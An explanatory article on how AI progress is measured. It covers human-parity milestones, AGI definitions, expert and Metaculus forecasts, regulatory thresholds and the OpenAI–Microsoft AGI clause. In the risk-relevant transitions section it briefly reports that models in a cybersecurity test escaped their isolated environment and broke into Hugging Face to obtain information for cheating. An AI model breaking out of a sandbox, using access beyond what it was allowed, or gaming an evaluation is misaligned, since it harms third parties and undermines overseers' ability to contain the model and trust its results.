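# Human-Parity Milestones and Other Measures of AI Progress

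## What a measure of AI progress is for, and what "human-level" means

Measures of AI progress are the quantities and tests that researchers, companies and governments use to judge how capable artificial intelligence has become. Many compare machines with people. AI meets a human-parity milestone when it performs as well as humans, on one task or on all of them. The most discussed milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Other measures track the length of tasks AI can finish, the market value of its work, the amount of computation used to train it, how well it predicts text, or whether it can perform a specific dangerous task.

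Whether AI has reached a milestone such as AGI can depend on the measure used. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Brockman named no test, and the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that no generally accepted test exists.

### Forecasting and triggering

For forecasting when something will happen, *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* recommends tracking specific abilities that lie on the path to AGI and give notice before any unmistakable alarm. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) proposed that experts find such signs by jointly drawing a causal graph of milestones and their dependencies, then looking in it for "canaries", named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

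A regulator wants a measure that can trigger a rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that advised the state's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and places whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny. AI companies have written similar rules for themselves. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls them if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the company delays the model if necessary. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of one company's policy, counts these commitments among the foundations of California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

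A forecast can be about an event that is hard to verify, or that people will recognise only in hindsight, as long as the event matters. A rule, however, needs a yes-or-no answer while there is still time to act, based on evidence that a sceptical outsider would accept, and the companies under the rule often have reason to prefer a no.

A measure can therefore suit one use and not the other. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed forecasting the arrival of "self-sufficient" AI: a population of AI systems, with the chips, robots and power supply they run on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. This is a good forecasting target because it bears directly on the risk of AI wiping out humanity. AI systems that did so before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. But it would be a very poor trigger for adopting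 protections, and Cotra warns against waiting for it.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, has the opposite strengths. A developer can estimate it before training begins, so everyone knows early which models a rule will cover. But the California working group found that it predicts risk poorly, since it leaves out how a model reaches its users and what they do with it. The group would use compute, if at all, as an easily applied first filter, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reaches the same conclusion. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers favour well-designed compute thresholds, while others would avoid them altogether.

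### Risk-relevant transitions

Forecasters and regulators are both trying to identify risk-relevant transitions, the points at which AI becomes able to cause a kind of harm, or a speed of change, that existing safeguards do not cover. The three examples that matter most here correspond to the three categories that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks.

The first is a model becoming able to guide someone without expertise through making and releasing a biological weapon. The second is autonomous hacking, in which AI finds and exploits software flaws without a skilled person directing each step. OpenAI disclosed a case in July 2026. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington policy institute CSIS, models in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that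 helped them cheat.

The third is AI speeding up AI research. Faster research harms nobody directly, but it could bring all the other dangerous abilities sooner than the people preparing for them expect. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites a call by scientists from several countries for a "red line" against AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. The paper also notes that nobody has settled what meaningful approval would involve.

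Many impressive abilities fall outside this class. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He included only those whose protections would be hard to put in place, because developers can apply easy fixes early. OpenAI asks that a risk be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable.

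The harm a model makes possible also depends on who uses it. CSIS pictures each actor on a partly built ladder, with money, materials and expertise as rungs and a harmful outcome at the top. AI can add some rungs but not all of them; it can explain uranium enrichment, for example, but cannot supply a centrifuge. The same model may therefore take a well-equipped laboratory most of the way to a weapon while leaving a novice far from one. AI-assisted hacking has advanced faster than AI-assisted biology partly because nearly everything hacking requires is digital.

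### Where humans enter the measurement

Measures of AI progress use human performance in different ways. A parity milestone marks when AI reaches human performance and does not measure any progress after that.

Human performance can also supply the unit of measurement. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an AI is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. No particular length marks equality with people, and researchers can extend the scale as long as they can find or estimate human times for longer tasks. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, consider time horizons more meaningful than bare benchmark scores, but caution that the people who supply the times, often software engineers, are a narrow and biased sample.

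Other measures use people as a comparison group. Tests of paid work compare an AI's output with a professional's. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only their usual resources. In one uplift study reported by CSIS, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. A separate laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed the multistage work. Success in writing a protocol therefore may not carry over to the laboratory.

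Few measures in use are entirely independent of humans. Training compute and pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, don't involve human performance. But people wrote most of the text on which developers compute loss, and governments adopted compute as a proxy for abilities and harms that they describe in human terms, such as what an amateur could do with a model's help. Indices that combine many benchmarks include any human comparisons those benchmarks make, and *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit et al., 2026) observes that benchmarks often use human performance as their main yardstick.

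### One system, several verdicts

"Human-level" would be a fairly clear description if AI abilities rose together. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people, but not in current AI. Researchers call a system "jagged" when it has a mix of far-above-human and below-human skills.

The invented scores below, out of 100, show how this affects the label. The "best expert" column combines the scores of six people, each the best at one skill, so no single person would match it.

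| Skill | Novice | Median professional | Best expert | AI system |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recalling facts | 20 | 55 | 85 | 98 |
| Writing code | 5 | 60 | 95 | 85 |
| Finding software flaws | 5 | 50 | 90 | 75 |
| Writing a report | 40 | 65 | 90 | 62 |
| Planning a long project | 30 | 65 | 90 | 25 |
| Learning on the job | 50 | 65 | 90 | 15 |
| **Average** | **25** | **60** | **90** | **60** |

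This system is superhuman if judged by its best skill, since it recalls facts better than the best expert, and subhuman if judged by its worst, since it learns on the job less well than a novice. Its average across the six skills is above the novice's, exactly level with the median professional's and well below the best experts'. All three judgments are correct, but the average would change if a seventh skill were added or one of the six were given more weight.

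In a risk-relevant transition, the score for the skill involved matters more than the average. For hacking, the relevant score is the 75 for finding software flaws, which is already above the median professional. A forecaster waiting for the lowest score to reach human level would have had no warning of this.

Real systems show the same pattern. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) expresses each result as a z-score, *z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *x* is the model's score, *μ* the human average and *σ* the standard deviation among humans. It suggests capping extreme values, for example at 3 in either direction. Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, which gives *z* = 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% where the human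 average was 64.2% and the standard deviation 22.8 points, which gives *z* = −1.02.

The mean of the two is 0.49, about half a standard deviation better than people. This mean mixes two populations, because Morris and colleagues treat the mathematics baseline as expert and the puzzle baseline as simply human. They offer the calculation as an illustration of method, and it also shows how easily readers can miss the choice of baseline when they see only a single figure.

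Romero and colleagues try to set a constant baseline by using the world's population. They place a task at level *L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*), where *p* is the share of that population that would succeed at it. If the base *B* is 10, one person in ten can do a task at level 1 and one in a hundred can do a task at level 2. Nobody has tested the world's population, so the team uses a language model to extrapolate from groups that have taken tests, such as the pupils in international school surveys. The best versions of the method predicted a whole sample's results from those of its subgroups with low error. This is encouraging, but it is a much smaller extrapolation than from pupils to humanity.

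Even when the human comparison group is fixed, the software around a model can change the result. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model explores unfamiliar environments. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the organisers' standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

### Stand-in or shorthand

Some researchers would drop the term "human-level." Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that the human level "is an arbitrary point." On this view, the term is only a stand-in for the thresholds that matter, and it becomes less useful as AI approaches them.

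An AI can be dangerous without reaching human parity, because it can make up for a weakness with an unrelated strength. Chess programs beat grandmasters by searching enormous numbers of positions, which made up for their weaker intuition. A hacking system could similarly try thousands of approaches where an expert would pick three. It is also not obvious that parity is enough to make an AI dangerous, since one AI exactly as good as a human researcher adds only one researcher. The pace of research changes when that AI is cheap and fast and someone runs a hundred thousand copies, but a comparison of skill doesn't measure price, speed or the number of copies.

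Defenders of the phrase "human-level" reply that people understand it. Romero and colleagues regard comparison with humans as critical for telling policymakers and the public about risk, since everyone has some intuition of what people can and cannot do. Karnofsky relies on the same intuition when he asks what would happen if an AI had the abilities of a given kind of human expert and many users could run copies of it. General ability may also be a warning sign. Morris and colleagues argue that complex attacks need several skills at once, so dangerous peaks in ability become more likely as a system's weakest abilities improve. They give no data for this, and they add that anyone who tracks only the weakest abilities could be surprised by the peaks.

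Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, gives a fair account of what went wrong with the related term AGI. When such systems were far off, the term was a useful way to refer to AI much more general than the narrow systems of the time. Now AI meets some people's definitions and falls well short of others'. Toner recommends naming a specific milestone, such as fully automated AI research, and saying why it would change things. That advice seems clearly right as a general rule, but "human-level" is still acceptable shorthand in conversation if the speaker can say which skill and which humans they mean.

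### Four questions for any measure

Forecasters and regulators choosing a measure should first consider what it tracks. The California working group advises matching the quantity to the purpose of the rule, using test results for hacking ability if the worry is misuse and the number of users if the worry is society's dependence on a model. Many measures track something related to the risk rather than the risk itself, and the people who rely on them then forget the difference. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a score equal to a human's on a coding test as evidence of "specialised competence under well-defined conditions".

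To give warning, a measure also has to change before the risk does. Developers can estimate compute before training, evaluators can test abilities only once there is a model to test, and harm becomes visible only after release. Duties that apply early in development need a measure that is available by then. If a developer learns only after release that its model counts as high-risk, it is too late to follow rules about handling the training data. An early measure can still fail as a warning if it rises steadily through the dangerous point and nothing distinguishes that point from the others.

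It also helps to ask how the measure could mislead. Companies may aim at the number itself, which makes it a worse indicator of what it was meant to track. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes two errors that follow from relying on compute alone: missing harmful systems below the threshold and flagging harmless ones above it. Tests of ability have other problems. Karnofsky observes that an easy test gives real reassurance while models fail it, but once they pass, it can neither reassure nor show clear danger.

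The last consideration is who can observe the measure. Outsiders with access to a model can rerun a test of what it does. To check training compute, they need some view of the computers the developer used, and they may be unable to see the size of the training data. The California working group cites an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that when a regulated company alone decides whether a rule applies to it, the result can be "widespread null compliance", in which company after company concludes that the rule does not apply.

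## Surveys and forecasts of human-level AI

Researchers have surveyed AI experts about human-level AI often enough to compare the answers over time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. It was the largest survey of its kind up to then. The results are now dated, because respondents answered less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

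### Two definitions, two dates

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." They defined full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

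Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve *F*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) to each person's answers to estimate the probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years, and then averaged the *n* curves: *F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *F*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*). The headline dates are the years in which this average reaches 50%, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. The average reaches 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for full automation.

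Earlier surveys with nearly the same wording had produced a similar gap.

| Survey year | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

These dates are in the wrong order. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than HLMI, but three groups of respondents put it at least about seventy years later.

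Grace and colleagues do not know why, but suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job likely to be among the last automated. Picturing a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, where they describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment.

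A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and gave the years, while the others received fixed years and gave the probabilities. The forecasts reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years with the first format and 34 years with the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight.

The dates are therefore not very reliable. Changes between surveys that used the same wording are better evidence. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after moving by only one year in the previous six. The question format cannot explain this shift, because even the later of the two 2023 answers was sooner than the combined 2022 answer, which was 37 years away. Researchers had changed their minds, but the survey does not show whether their new view was more accurate.

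### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, since 2025. It includes AI scientists, economists and people from industry, along with "superforecasters", who have strong records on shorter-range questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for April and May 2026.

For this survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists forecast whether most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance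 by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree this century. Including it makes the chance of AGI by 2050 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date at about 2057. This is approximate because the medians may come from different people.

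The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so comparing 2050 with the earlier survey's 2047 doesn't show how much experts changed their minds in three years. The panel's definition is easier to meet in that it excludes physical work and lets the machine cost more than a person, but harder in that the system must be on sale and most of the panel must agree.

Among panel experts who took part in both surveys, the share who thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely match that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity, rose from 38% to 53% in nine months. Some of the panel's short-range forecasts also went out of date quickly. The median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

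### Milestones already passed

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2047 or 2050. But AI has already matched or beaten people at several tasks that once seemed to require general intelligence, and what happened after each shows how informative a parity milestone can be.

IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay on AI timelines, recalls that people once assumed a computer would have to master "thinking" to play chess, because the only chess players they knew were people. Deep Blue's fast search through chess positions did not help it do anything else, and the match led to no wider change in what machines could do.

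Go has far too many possible positions for that kind of search to work on its own. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. It combined search with neural networks that had learned which moves looked promising. These methods carried over to other games, and a later DeepMind system, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. But systems of this kind did not become capable of general work.

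Go also provides the clearest example of a machine reaching a human result in a different way from people. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes a program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat it.

To beat KataGo, the attacker places a group of stones and lets KataGo form a ring around it. The attacker then slowly encircles the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

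A competent human would see the danger, because a person's understanding of which groups are safe extends to unusual shapes. KataGo learned mainly from games against itself, which probably contained few rings of this kind. Its wins over strong players were evidence only of how well it played in the positions that strong players usually reach.

Alan Turing proposed a broader test in 1950, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), ran it with five-minute conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed only when given a paragraph of instructions to adopt a particular human persona. Judges then picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with 36% without the persona. No visible change followed, since millions of people were already using chatbots for work that this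 test does not measure.

Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes chess and the Turing test as proxies for reasoning, which people cared about but found hard to measure. Both were tidy tests that seemed to require reasoning. Their tidiness made them easy to score, but it also allowed solutions that do not work elsewhere. The essay, written when GPT-4 was new, recommended watching for theorems and discoveries that are valuable in their own right. It argued that a single result could be luck, but a series across different fields would be strong evidence of an important new ability.

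Mathematics has since provided such a series. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which the problems have known answers. That score was enough for a gold medal. Fourteen months later, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

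More results followed within weeks. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on standard approximate methods is extremely hard. In November, mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem.

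Forecasters had expected all this much later. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a problem of this class without human input within 27 years. They expected AI to routinely produce theorems fit for top journals in 22 years. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median forecast for an AI independently solving a Millennium problem was December 2035, based on only 17 people (*When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability*, 2024). That question also requires a peer-reviewed publication, which would come some time after the proof.

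Members of the standing panel were closer, but divided. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives a 60% chance that AI will solve such a problem or substantially help solve it by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less.

Unlike a chess victory, a mathematical proof is useful however a machine finds it, and a computer can check each step, which leaves less room for a hidden weakness like KataGo's. The olympiad result was also an early sign of what came next in mathematics, but the mathematical results so far are weak evidence about whether AI can manage a company or repair a boiler.

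### The AGI questions on Metaculus

Metaculus combines predictions from volunteers and scores their accuracy. Anyone who wants to score a forecast of AGI needs terms that a judge can apply, and the site has settled on lists of tests. It runs two main questions. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which a user named Anthony (2020) posted, requires a single system to:

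- pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition;
- work out what pronouns refer to in deliberately ambiguous sentences;
- score as well as a 75th-percentile student on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam;
- explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

*When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) replaces these tests with harder ones. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of the terms. The system must get through a two-hour conversation, with images and audio, in which experts ask questions meant to expose it as a machine. It must also assemble a detailed model car from instructions when given a suitable robot body, score at least 90% on average on a large set of exam questions, and pass a demanding programming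 test.

Both questions were still open in mid-2026, and their median dates had moved in both directions.

| When forecasters answered | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| Autumn 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

On Metaculus, the middle half of the mid-2026 forecast for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036. In 2020, Sarma and colleagues put the median much later, at about 2070. For the weaker question, forecasters pushed the median date nine months later between late 2024 and mid-2026. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a date in 2023 that forecasters have since pushed about a year later.

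Sarma and colleagues argue that concrete terms make the dates on such sites too early, because a short list of tests is easier to satisfy than most ideas of AGI. The terms can also make the dates too late. The weaker question requires that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Today's leading models very probably fail this condition because developers train them on much of the internet, so a model could help settle a Millennium problem and still not qualify. Someone must also run the tests and publish the result, and companies have little reason to teach their best model a 1984 video game under these restrictions. A forecaster therefore has to predict how people will apply the rules as well as how capable AI will be.

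### Where forecasters stood in late 2026

The mathematical results changed some people's expectations of AI in general. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

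This forecast assumes that progress in mathematics will carry over to other fields. Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a proof checker can confirm an answer almost immediately, so a system can make many attempts and learn which ones worked. Parts of AI research are similar, since a researcher can measure whether a change improved a model. Other fields give slower and less certain feedback. Progress in mathematics is therefore better evidence for Patel's claim about AI researchers than for the claim about every field.

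Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gave a longer timeline in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate Patel published. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, and Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI would speed up its own development enough to become better than any human expert.

Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 are dates for different events, so the ten-year gap doesn't measure how much they disagree. An AI could equal the best expert in every field while people still did some of the work, for instance because robots were scarce or unreliable. But the two also disagree about how soon expert-level AI is likely to arrive, since Patel expects by 2030 something close to what Erdil considers unlikely before 2029.

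The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used another target, which Sarma and colleagues describe as AI that equals or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills. This is stricter than the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which compares AI with a 90th-percentile professional and allows it to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job. Forecast dates for these targets are therefore not interchangeable.

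### The case for asking about parity

Despite these problems, it is still worth asking when AI will match humans at everything. Most tests of AI stop being useful for comparison within a few years, once the best systems pass them. A question about every human task stays useful until AI can match humans at all of them. Researchers were able to ask it in the same words in 2016 and 2023, and could do so again in 2030.

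While any part of production still needs people, that part limits how much the rest can speed up. If machines could do every part more cheaply than people, firms could expand by building more machines, without hiring anyone. People could then lose the bargaining power they have because others need their labour. A test of one skill, however hard, cannot show when machines have reached that point.

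The first argument is only partly right, because people may not answer a question consistently even when its wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their date for HLMI 13 years earlier and their date for full automation 48 years earlier. Over the same period, they moved their dates for 32 specific tasks only one year earlier on average. If they had changed the general dates because AI was mastering individual tasks faster, the task dates should have moved more. Researchers seem to have based the general dates more on the mood of the field after ChatGPT than on any detailed reassessment. The dates are still useful as a record of what experts believed, which can influence policy.

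The argument from discontinuity is stronger, but the surveyed researchers did not expect a discontinuity. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. They may have underestimated the speed of progress, as they did with mathematics. In either case, full substitution comes only after AI has mastered the hardest tasks, which may be too late to serve as a warning of dangers from any one skill.

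Some narrower items in the same survey were more useful to regulators. One asked when AI would be able to find and fix a security flaw in an open-source program with more than 100,000 users, with no human help after a one-sentence instruction. Attackers also have to find such a flaw before they can exploit it. Respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do the whole task within ten years, decades before their date for full automation.

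## Definitions of AGI and the clause in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract

Between 2019 and April 2026, the definition of AGI had direct financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft had paid for access to OpenAI's technology, and their contract would have ended some or all of that access once OpenAI reached AGI. The companies rewrote this clause several times and then dropped it. Over the same years, some researchers tried to make AGI measurable, while others argued that the field should abandon it as a goal.

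### The history of the clause

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft invested in the company in July 2019. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft could therefore build products on technology that came before AGI, while OpenAI kept control of AGI itself.

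The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The Verge reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* that the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as the charter. According to The Information, OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access by deciding that OpenAI's AI qualified as AGI. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

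Microsoft later relied on OpenAI's models for products such as Copilot, which made the clause a serious risk. In December 2024, The Information, as quoted by Willison, described a further agreement from 2023. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

This test concerns the ability to generate profit, not any human ability. OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn, and the test was whether they could expect to receive everything due to them. That makes sense as a commercial term, but it is less exact than a sum of money suggests, because someone would have to forecast the profit, which depends on prices, competitors and costs as well as on what the AI can do. *Pathways to AGI* points out that if ordinary product profits counted, the clause would only set a time limit,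 of perhaps ten years.

The charter's definition apparently stayed in force as well. Wired reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's board could still declare AGI alone, but that OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement before claiming to have passed the profit test. Fortune (2025) describes the power to declare AGI as possible leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI would use it too early.

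In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced new terms under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end upon verification or in 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive rights would also last only until AGI.

Other rights no longer depended on AGI. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI. It could also itself pursue AGI, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, limits on computing power would apply.

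In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated jointly that the definition and the process had not changed, but they appear to have removed both two months later. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison and The Decoder conclude that the clause is gone.

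| Terms | Who decided whether AGI had arrived | What Microsoft would lose at AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Rights to AGI technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Revenue share, exclusivity and access to research methods |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed AGI had arrived. By then, such a claim no longer affected what OpenAI and Microsoft owed each other. Six months earlier, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the panel.

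### AGI as a legal trigger

The 2019 definition would have been hard for a judge to apply. "Most economically valuable work" could refer to most jobs, most hours or most wages, and the humans used for comparison could be average workers or the best in each field. *Pathways to AGI* describes a proposal by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, that would remove some of this ambiguity. An AI passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI, and the milestone is reached when AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. A court could apply that rule only after someone had run the test across much of the economy.

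The expert panel addressed a different problem, OpenAI's power to decide for itself whether it had achieved AGI. The published terms did not give the panel a more precise definition. The panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so OpenAI still controlled whether the question came up. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to The Decoder, two months before agreeing to terms that still depended on it.

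Under those terms, a declaration of AGI would have benefited OpenAI by ending its payments to Microsoft. Under a safety law, a finding of AGI would instead bring the company new duties. It could then have reason to argue in a contract dispute that its model was AGI and in a regulatory dispute that it was not, and a vague definition would leave room for both arguments. *Pathways to AGI* adds that such a threshold may reward delay, ambiguity about capabilities or gradual changes to the definition. Outsiders can exploit the vagueness too. In his lawsuit, Musk claimed that OpenAI's GPT-4 and two of its later versions were already a form of AGI.

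Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* described a dispute over the contract as almost inevitable. The companies avoided one by switching to dates and a cap on payments, which are easy to verify. Microsoft cited "greater predictability" as a benefit of the new agreement. The companies probably had reasons for the change besides the difficulty of defining AGI, since the agreement also let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider.

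A commercial licence can expire in 2032 whatever AI can do by then, but regulators need safety rules that respond to what AI can do. A rule based on human parity needs to specify the tasks, the people AI is compared with and the pass mark. It also has to allow someone other than the company to start the assessment.

### Three ways to measure AGI

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, replaces the single milestone with a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones. The other ranks performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares the AI only with people who are literate and fluent in English. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso"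 system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Its performance on the rest can be higher or lower. The team did not supply a test, and left open which tasks to include, what proportion a system must master and whether any tasks should be compulsory. They classed the leading chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging AGI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) notes that the level closest to most earlier ideas of AGI is "Competent AGI", which the team did not think any public system had reached.

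*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten broad abilities taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10 points and is divided into narrower skills with example tasks. A system's AGI score is the sum of its points, out of 100. The authors set the standard of a well-educated adult themselves and did not test a representative sample of people on the same tasks.

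*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a second framework from Google DeepMind, argues that existing tests of AGI lack robust comparisons with people and do not cover the full breadth of human cognition. It proposes ten faculties, eight of them basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

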